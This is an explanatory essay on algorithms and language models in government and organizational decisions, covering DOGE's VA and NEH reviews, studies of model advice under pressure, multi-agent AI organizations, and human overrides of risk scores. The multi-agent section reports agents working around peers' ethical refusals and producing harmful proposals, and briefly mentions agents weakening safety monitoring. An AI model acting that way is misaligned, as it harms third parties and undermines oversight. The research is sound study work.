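The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces and pays them benefits. In February 2025, an executive order gave the VA 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who spent nearly two months at DOGE, wrote a program to sort them. Truthout reported that he had no experience in health care or government.

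ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, obtained the code and prompts and published an analysis of them in 2025. The program sent only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to a language model twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract's total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for.

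He told the model to mark anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", along with work that VA staff could easily do themselves. The prompt's opening lines, which Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints, exempted medical-records systems and other health technology that directly supported care. But he did not explain in the prompt what made a consultant "necessary" or a price "reasonable".

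The criteria about patient care and in-house work influenced the results most. Nearly every explanation the model produced included the phrase "direct patient care", and about a third included the claim that VA staff could do the work. Lavingia conceded that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from hiring people for that work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies government use of AI, told ProPublica that the VA could buy many of these services more cheaply from outside, and that doing them in-house could take staff away from patients.

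The model marked several contracts for internet service, on the grounds that the internet was several steps removed from patient care. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values, which were available in a public database all along.

A more revealing mistake involved a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model found none of the details it was looking for in the contract, but marked it anyway because it had no evidence that the work was essential. Missing information therefore counted against a contract, even though the program withheld most of the text of long documents from the model.

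Lavingia thought one set of instructions probably came from a colleague's complaint that the tool wasn't "being aggressive enough". ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to past errors were about contracts the model had failed to mark. If programmers correct only missed cancellations, the list of marked contracts will tend to grow with each revision, whether or not the added contracts are wasteful.

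### What happened to the list

Lavingia said that the list he gave VA employees had the munchable contracts at the top, and that the VA cancelled no contracts without human review. Many people inside the department told ProPublica that they couldn't tell who made the final decisions. The VA defended its use of AI to examine contracts as "a commonsense precedent".

The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. When GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described the case, the VA had cancelled about 600 contracts in total, so at most about 30% of the marked ones. Reviewers may have decided to keep many of the others, or not reached them yet. Either way, the VA does not seem to have treated the list as binding.

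The list could still have influenced the reviewers, because people with 30 days to review every contract will probably start at the top. These figures don't show how many of the 600 contracts would have survived without the tool. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

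### The humanities grant review

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and public education. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, writers and researchers sued, and their lawsuit produced emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony about how officials had chosen the grants. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) sets out this evidence and the federal judge's ruling on it.

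Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff first rated the agency's grants since January 2021 by how closely they related to these subjects. Then two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over the review. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

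Fox looked for more grants to terminate among those the staff had not linked to DEI. He gave ChatGPT only their short descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be a yes or no with an explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it, so part of the criterion came from the model's training. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

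ChatGPT answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, because sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promoted DEI. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but no for a programme on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to terminate grants and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it in the case. A simpler explanation is that Fox asked whether each project related "at all" to an undefined term, and almost any work on history or culture could be said to do so.

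### Who decided, and what the court ruled

By law, the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had authority over its grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should continue, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them. McDonald testified that he didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT.

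McDonald also testified that he was "the final decider", but McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and terminated others. The two DOGE employees had the real authority, although McDonald had formal authority.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful for three reasons:

- Congress had given DOGE no power to choose which NEH grants to end.
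- The government had penalized grant holders for views it associated with DEI, and for their perceived association with the Biden administration, which violated the First Amendment.
- It had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to select grants, which violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an intermediate step, but the government could not identify one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with them. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately.

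The government had also argued that the case belonged in a court that hears contract claims. McMahon disagreed, but acknowledged that the Supreme Court's emergency orders in two other grant disputes had left some questions about the proper court unresolved.

### How a definition would change the list

Fox could have defined DEI in one more sentence. The table compares his wording with two possible definitions. ChatGPT gave the answers in the second column, except the one for the workshop, which is invented. The answers under the two definitions are what one would expect from a model that followed them, though nobody has run this test.

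| Project | "Relate at all to DEI", undefined | DEI means studying or serving a minority group | DEI means hiring or training people with regard to race or sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Pops recordings | Yes | No | No |
| Discussions about Chinese American veterans | Yes | Yes | No |
| War literature for West Texas veterans | No | No | No |
| Workshop on hiring more minority museum staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

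Choosing between these definitions is a policy decision. Under the broader one, the government stops funding research on minority groups, while under the narrower one it continues to fund that research but not certain employment programmes. In his testimony, Fox described a minority project as one "inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender", which is close to the broader definition. If he had typed that description into the prompt, the model would have returned "yes" for fewer unrelated projects, but a lawyer who read the prompt would have seen immediately that he was selecting grants by race and sex.

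A prompt's default for unclear cases can matter as much as its definitions. If Lavingia had told the model to leave a contract unmarked when its purpose was unclear, the model would probably not have marked the one for ceiling lifts.

A better prompt would have changed the labels, but it might not have saved many humanities grants, because a presumption against Biden-era grants probably decided many cases regardless of the label. The government terminated 1,057 grants after labelling them DEI, but it also terminated several hundred without that label. McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate" after the Biden administration. DOGE spared only about 40 of that administration's grants, many of them for archival projects such as editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

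### A prompt compared with a regulation

Issuing a federal regulation requires authority from Congress, but anyone with access to a language model can write a prompt. Lavingia and Fox wrote their prompts as DOGE staff working inside other agencies. Neither had experience in the field whose contracts or grants he was sorting.

An agency normally publishes a regulation before enforcing it. Lavingia posted his prompt on his own GitHub page, but Fox's became public only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed the criteria for choosing grants. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. These documents affected the outcome, because she had earlier found too little evidence that DOGE had exceeded its authority.

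Agencies must usually invite public comments on a proposed regulation, but federal law exempts many rules about grants and contracts, so a regulation would not have guaranteed consultation in either case. NEH has an advisory council of 26 private citizens with expertise in the humanities, which reviews applications before the agency awards most grants. The government acknowledged that the council's members had no part in the terminations.

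Regulations often take months or years to change, and an agency normally has to publish the change and give a reason. Someone can change a prompt in a minute. That speed is useful when the instructions are wrong, and Fox could have fixed the Boston Pops error the same afternoon. But quick edits can also leave no record of why they were made. One list in the VA prompt begins at number 2, and Lavingia told ProPublica he didn't know why. He guessed that he had disagreed with the first item.

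An investigator can change one word of the prompt and rerun the whole review, but only if the agency has saved the prompt, the model version and the documents as well as the final list.

Political appointees may lawfully set priorities, and an elected government would struggle to govern if every change of emphasis required a new regulation. The government argued similarly in court that a new administration may reassess existing programmes, and McMahon agreed that it may prefer different projects in future, within the law and the Constitution. But Congress had told NEH to support work on the cultures of minority and tribal communities, and DOGE treated those subjects as grounds for termination.

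Trump's orders were public, so anyone could read and criticize the general priority. Decisions about what counted as DEI or patient care came later, in a prompt or in the model's interpretation of it. An agency could keep much of the speed of using a model if the responsible official approved and published these definitions before anyone ran it.

### The five questions

1. **What was the declared purpose?** The government said it wanted to reduce spending and make it fit the new administration's policies. At NEH, this included ending support for DEI.
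2. **Which item would have changed the decisions?** At the VA, different instructions about patient care and in-house work would have changed which contracts the tool marked, though how many cancellations they would have changed is unknown. At NEH, a definition of DEI would have changed the labels, but dropping the presumption against Biden-era grants would probably have saved more projects.
3. **Who saw the problem?** VA staff corrected contract values, and Lavingia acknowledged that his tool made mistakes. McDonald objected to some of the NEH terminations before they happened.
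4. **Who had authority to change that item?** Lavingia could rewrite the VA prompt, but many VA employees couldn't tell who made the final decisions. McDonald had the legal authority at NEH, while Fox and Cavanaugh controlled the prompt and the list without any authority from Congress.
5. **What did change it?** DOGE staff revised the VA prompt to mark more contracts. At NEH, the court cancelled all the terminations at once and barred the government from ending the same grants again on similar unlawful grounds. It left the administration free to set lawful priorities for future grants.

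## Language models as advisers and as staff

Justin Fox could easily have rewritten his ChatGPT prompt, but he could not have changed how OpenAI had trained the model. Before a vendor sells access to a language model, it usually trains the model towards aims such as safety and honesty. This alignment training affects what the model will recommend to an organization that uses it as an adviser. Some organizations also use several copies of a model as staff, each with its own job. Together, these copies can produce work that a single copy would refuse to do if given the whole task.

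### What an adviser will recommend

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) defines its title term as the range of recommendations a client can obtain from a model. The vendor sets this range through training. In Park's account, the client organization's prompts and procedures, and the questions its staff ask, can only move the model within that range.

One of Park's test scenarios concerns a food factory where contamination is below the legal limit but rising. The model must choose either to continue production while monitoring the levels or to halt production and find the source. Park put the question 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, a looming bankruptcy and a threat from competitors. The 20 scenarios covered subjects such as safety, honesty and privacy. In each, one option matched values that vendors have published, and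 the other served a legitimate business aim.

Park counted a reversal when a model chose the vendor's kind of option at least half the time when the choice was described in neutral terms, but less than half the time under pressure. The test included small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and versions of Meta's Llama from before and after its final training.

| Model | Scenarios where it first favoured the vendor's kind of option | Reversals under pressure |
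|---|---|---|
| Llama before final training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama after final training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The vendors' models differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT reversed in seven of nine tests and Claude in one. Neither reversed on physical safety or honesty. A company's choice of vendor therefore partly determines which trade-offs its adviser will support.

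Park describes the limit mathematically as a budget for how far a model's answers can move from their starting point. If a model picks the vendor's kind of option with probability $p$, then bringing it to even odds requires a budget of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{p} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p}.$$

This comes to 0.51 when $p$ is 90% and 1.61 when it is 99%, so a reversal becomes much harder as $p$ approaches 100%. If the budget is smaller than the formula requires, no prompt will produce a reversal.

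However, nobody can observe the budget, so Park has to infer it from whether the answers changed. The prompts were deliberately simple. A model whose answers did not change under three short statements of pressure might still change them when given a page of relevant detail, so Park's conclusion that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes further than the experiment supports.

The figure for untrained Llama is also less impressive than it looks, because some of its 20 reversals were probably chance. In the ten scenarios that counted, it had favoured the vendor's kind of option only 58% of the time on average, and a model answering at random would often score that high in 50 tries. The trained version favoured that kind of option 92% of the time at first in its 19 scenarios and still did so 82% of the time under pressure, which chance does not explain.

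A client may also be right to want firm advice. Contaminated food is just as dangerous when the factory is close to bankruptcy, so a good human adviser might recommend halting production whether or not it is. A more informative test would change a fact that should affect the recommendation, such as by adding a second laboratory's finding that a faulty sensor caused the rising readings. A model that still recommended a halt would be ignoring evidence, whereas if it changed its answer, its earlier firmness would only have been resistance to pressure.

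Park's other experiment is harder to defend on those grounds, because it had no obviously right answers. The two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. Before the final training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The weights it gave the five groups were about as unequal as before, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another. A client who saw only the trained model's answers could not tell that its priorities had changed.

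### What the manager's signature is worth

A manager who signs off on a model's recommendation has formal authority over the decision. Park argues that real authority can pass to the system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs, within limits the vendor controls. If a model recommends halting production in every case of a given kind, its advice contains no information about the particular factory. A manager who accepts that advice is applying the vendor's general policy, even if he reads it as a judgment about his factory.

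The manager can still reject the advice, so the loss of control depends on how much the organization relies on that advice. Park suspects that this reliance will be greatest where colleagues disagree. If they let a model settle a dispute about safety and speed, nobody has to win the argument, but an organization that does this often may get worse at settling such disputes itself. Nobody has tested this, but it fits Cyert and March's description of managers who put off ranking their goals.

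A client could learn a lot about a model before buying it. Park recommends testing each model on the kinds of decisions the organization makes, repeating the test whenever the vendor updates the model, and requiring human review where the answers hardly change. The original test took 4,000 short answers from each model, which is cheap compared with most corporate purchases.

### A consultancy and a software team made of models

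*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI organization as a group of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built two kinds of AI organization and compared each with a single agent running the same model.

The first was a consultancy that wrote proposals for clients. Its managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final document. Its ten scenarios came from enforcement actions by ten American federal agencies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities. (Countrywide Financial paid $335 million in 2011 to settle claims of discriminatory lending.)

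The second was a software team in which a project manager divided up the work and coders approved one another's code. It had two tasks:

- **News recommendations.** The team had to build a system that picks the 50 articles likely to get the most views, while keeping misinformation below 5%. The researchers had given false articles more views on average, so these aims conflicted.
- **Intensive care.** The team had to build a system that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

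Shen and colleagues ran each consultancy scenario 15 times and each software task 50 times. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the single consultant a list of the same roles and told it to simulate a discussion among them. Seven grader models scored every proposal from 1 to 7 for business value, and again for adherence to principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished code on new data and measured the results.

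With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on adherence. In a shorter account with the same title, Shen, Zhu and colleagues report scores from 0 to 1 for the bank scenario. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for adherence, while the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35.

Across the ten consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the 7-point adherence scale. Most of this gap remained when Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, which were more common among single agents and count as nearly perfect adherence. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, about 78% of the original.

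The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the grader models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings but still large. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so the ratings don't show how much people would agree with one another.

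The business scores for the consultancy should be treated with more caution, because the graders' instructions favoured proposals that stuck to the client's problem over ones that turned to a "more generic or ethical" one. A single agent therefore lost business points for offering the bank a financial-health programme for borrowers, which means the scoring itself created part of the trade-off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organizations' business advantage was 0.55 in the consultancy, but only 0.09 for news and 0.16 for intensive care, where the scores came from running the code.

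### How a group loses a constraint that each member has

The agents' emails show how the consultancy could end up with a proposal that a single agent would have refused to write:

1. Each agent received a role. Some considered the client's whole request, while others worked only on their own part, such as financial projections or a web search.
2. Some of the agents that considered the whole request objected to it or refused to take part.
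3. Agents that were willing to continue ignored the objections or stopped emailing the agents that had raised them.
4. The communications director wrote the proposal from the contributions that arrived. It often dealt with an objection by adding a caveat to the plan instead of dropping it.

One organization proposed that the bank look for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and offer them automatic refinancing that would extend their loans. In response to ethical concerns from some agents, the organization added a plan for documenting the bank's reasons in case regulators asked, but it did not change the lending strategy.

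A small calculation shows how much this depends on the procedure. Suppose five agents each refuse a task 40% of the time, independently of one another. If any one of them can stop the project, it stops in

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

of cases. If the others can work around anyone who refuses, it stops only when all five do, which happens about 1% of the time. The agents have the same values in both cases, and the rule for handling a refusal decides whether those values matter. (Copies of one model would not refuse independently, so the real difference would be smaller.)

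In the software team, the constraint could disappear when the project manager divided the work. One organization wrote in its documentation that it aimed to minimize misinformation, but a different agent had written code that ranked articles by

$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}.$$

At a confidence of 0.8, an article with a misinformation score of 0.9 gets a ranking score of 0.87 and one with a misinformation score of 0.1 gets 0.31, so the false article ranks first. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, which drew 4.1 million views. A single agent doing the same task subtracted points for misinformation. Its top articles drew 2.7 million views, and 20% of them were misinformation, still four times the permitted share.

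The faulty formula doesn't include views. It would make sense for ranking the articles moderators should check first, so the coder may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. If so, nobody on the team chose clicks over accuracy, even though the result looks from outside as if someone did. In another run, a coder who had received no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximized misinformation, then asked a colleague for approval. The colleague approved the strategy, despite having written a more balanced method for its own part.

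In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow a term from the study of human organizations that helps explain this. A worker's zone of indifference is the range of instructions the worker carries out without questioning them. The researchers warn that a wide zone becomes more dangerous as chains of delegation get longer. An agent asked only for a revenue forecast has no reason to refuse, even if the forecast is for a predatory loan, and each agent along the chain may see only a request of that kind. The group can then pursue a goal that none of its parts is pursuing, as with the actor and critic in machine learning.

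### Which changes closed the gap

Reorganizing the consultancy did not help much. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of it, with 3 to 16 agents, in hierarchies, flat groups and other arrangements. The agents' instructions mattered more. The researchers had told some agents to ignore ethics, and organizations with fewer such agents followed the principles more closely but scored lower on business.

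Shen and colleagues also report that simple forms of review did not close the gap. The software team already had a review step, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own code. The researchers suggest testing agents that monitor the whole organization, or rules that apply to all its members, in future work.

Changing the model made the largest difference. The table compares Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, with Opus 4.5, released that November, on a scale from 0 to 1.

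| Task | Single agent's lead in adherence, Opus 4.1 | Single agent's lead in adherence, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Intensive care | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | No significant change |

The researchers think Anthropic may have given Opus 4.5 extra alignment training for tasks involving email, which is how the consultants communicated. That would explain why the gap nearly vanished for the consultants, but not the improvement in intensive care. Even with the newer model, a few proposals about an election and a car plant scored very low.

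Sonnet 4, another Claude model, had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. Two OpenAI models had no gaps, but neither result is reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on adherence whether it worked alone or in a group. Agents running GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly, so their organization did worse than a single agent on business goals.

Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic situations exist in which a model follows its developer's published principles when it works alone but not when it is part of an organization. They do not claim that this happens with every model, or that their scores measure ethics in general. They also chose tasks in which profit and principle conflict, so the results don't show how often the problem would arise in ordinary work. They note that in both the bank and intensive-care tasks, the organizations sometimes found a solution that a client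 might well prefer, with high adherence and a middling business score.

Newer models still have trouble using what only one member of a group knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which the facts shared by four agents pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known to only one agent each pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A lone agent with decisive evidence is in much the same position as a lone ethical objector, although the test involved facts rather than ethical objections.

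In another of the company's experiments, three agents had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without at first knowing about the others. They assumed sabotage and began sabotaging one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or not at all. Anthropic concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents produces coordination on its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes more generally that a group may lack its members' safety properties, such as their willingness to accept correction. Similar problems also occur outside experiments. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

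### If institutions no longer need people

An organization made of people has to keep enough of them willing to do the work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think this is a large part of why institutions serve human interests at all. People steer institutions deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because governments and companies need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If a government treats its people badly enough, they may stop paying taxes, or its police may refuse orders.

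If AI systems can do the work, institutions depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can be less responsive to them. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because companies and governments that replace people with cheaper software will tend to outcompete those that don't. Institutions could drift away from what people want even while each system follows its instructions exactly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could eventually leave humanity permanently unable to influence its future.

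Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this even if they noticed it, because the same economic pressure affects the institutions they would use to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Government payments would help displaced workers, but would also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

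Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as something that merely happens to society. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and open conflict. People also respond to what they expect a technology to do, so the fear of losing control could cause upheaval long before anyone lost it. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, protest and checks between institutions. But they mostly explain why these would fail, and Jedlička is right that organized opposition has changed the course of a technology in many cases.

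Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet the United States provides them with Medicare. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people vote, and that the workers who pay for the programme expect to use it one day. To give the first answer, they would have to concede that voting can protect people whose labour nobody needs. The second would no longer be persuasive if few workers were left.

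An official who refuses an order has to be persuaded, replaced or dismissed, which takes time and may attract attention. In the consultancy experiment, the agents got past a refusal by emailing someone else. But human refusal is often a weak protection too. Colleen Taylor's warnings did not stop Robodebt. The need for an officer to check each file had done more to limit the harm, until averaging let the department raise debts without that check.

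In Park's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way to pressure in one of 60 cases, so it was probably firmer than many employees would be. Trained values could therefore replace some of the protection that institutions now get from human consent. But that protection would depend on the vendor, and a government that trained its own models could leave those values out. It might also fail when models work in groups, as it did with Opus 4.1. The improvement in Opus 4.5 suggests that developers can fix at least some of this problem when they try. These experiments involved small groups of agents doing short tasks, so they cannot confirm or refute a prediction about whole societies over decades.

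### The five questions

1. **What was the declared purpose?** A company that uses a model as an adviser wants recommendations that suit its own circumstances. The AI organizations had to meet their clients' business goals, using models trained to follow their developers' principles.
2. **Which item would have changed the decisions?** For the adviser, it was the vendor's final training, as the two versions of Llama show, though pressure in the prompt sometimes worked on GPT. For the AI organizations, switching to a newer model changed the results most. Giving the whole task to one agent also helped, and rearranging the hierarchy hardly did.
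3. **Who saw the problem?** Some agents in the consultancy objected to the proposals. Otherwise it was researchers, who ran the same test many times. A manager who asked a model for advice once would have had nothing to compare it with.
4. **Who had authority to change that item?** Vendors control the training. Clients can rewrite prompts, divide the work differently or change vendors. The agents that objected could decline to take part but had no power to stop the project.
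5. **What did change it?** Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 removed most of the gap in the consultancy and intensive-care tasks, possibly because of extra training, but not in the news task. Review by other agents did not remove it.

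## Whether staff can correct an algorithm

In the consultancy experiment, agents that objected to a proposal could not stop it. Human staff often have more power because many organizations let them override an algorithm. That power helps only if staff can tell when the algorithm is wrong and have a reason to correct it. The evidence from child-welfare workers, judges and doctors is mixed.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

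*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how managers can keep the right to decide and still lose control of the decisions. In the paper's model, a manager and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. If the manager learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The manager always has formal authority, but whenever she accepts a proposal she can't judge, the subordinate has real authority.

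Suppose a manager knows enough to choose for herself in 20% of cases, and an adviser always has a proposal ready. The adviser could be a person or a piece of software. Out of 100 decisions, the manager chooses in 20 and accepts the adviser's proposal in the other 80. If the adviser proposes what she would have wanted 70% of the time, she gets her preferred result in

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 76\%$$

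of cases. She keeps every formal right, yet she chooses in only one case in five.

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules subordinates as one measure of who has real authority. In this example, that count would understate the manager's influence. She agrees with the adviser in 14 of the 20 cases she understands, so the records contain only six rejections. They don't distinguish her 14 informed approvals from the 80 she gave without understanding the case.

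The model also predicts that a better adviser gets less scrutiny. Checking helps the manager only when the proposal is wrong, which happens in 30% of cases here. If the adviser improves until only 5% of its proposals are wrong, checking is worth a sixth as much. If she cuts her checking in proportion, she will know enough to choose in about 3% of cases. She then lets through about 5 bad proposals in every 100 cases, down from 24, but the share of bad proposals she catches falls from one in five to one in 30.

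*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical AI, raises the same concern about accurate models. An earlier experiment with recruiters, in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, also fits the prediction. Recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. This effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

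Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm since August 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It produces a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child will be placed outside the home or reported again. For a time, a technical fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones the model should have produced. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers ordered investigations of almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They were not just being cautious, since after the visits the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

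Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The county labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. Workers investigated 66% of the reports with this label, and 57% of those that had received it by mistake. Outside this group, inflated scores made little visible difference to workers' decisions.

The workers could listen to the call and look up the family's records, which contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the algorithm was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether newer workers, trained with the score from the start, would do as well.

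A later trial in Colorado tested whether workers could add something to an algorithm that was working properly. Teams of about five people met each weekday to discuss new reports. The algorithm used a family's history, but not the new allegation, to score how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose which families' scores the workers could see. The study covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

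Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams chose different families to investigate, without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted workers to discuss who had custody and what had recently changed at home. Grimon and Mills think the workers were also considering whether an investigation would help the child, which the score did not predict. If so, they were making up for a target variable that differed from what the agency wanted.

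The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had not specified the index in advance. The law also prevented the researchers from letting the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how it would have done. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

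### Judges who depart from risk scores

American bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Many judges receive a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but they often ignore it. In one experiment that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether judges improve decisions when they override an algorithm's recommendations. In the large city studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so the researchers could evaluate them by that outcome. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with an estimate of the rate if the algorithm had chosen the same number of defendants to release.

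About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The better and weaker judges had similar experience and used the information in the score in similar ways, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing about a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people in unrelated cases.

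These results are compatible with the ones from Allegheny County, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies tested different abilities. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed, mostly by comparing workers' decisions with the corrected score, that workers could notice when an algorithm was malfunctioning. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could beat an algorithm that was working as designed, which is much harder. Someone can easily be useful for catching faulty data and still make worse predictions than the model.

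Overrides can also be unfair. In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, according to research summarized in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). The score behind the recommendations was introduced as part of a bail reform, but racial gaps in release grew afterward.

### Doctors and language models

People who use automated advice sometimes follow it despite evidence that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers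 had made up the suggestions and deliberately made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often real products mislead radiologists.

Research on language models has found a similar problem, along with benefits. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 736 decisions, the model led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

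The sources made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the model in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the model's answer convincing.

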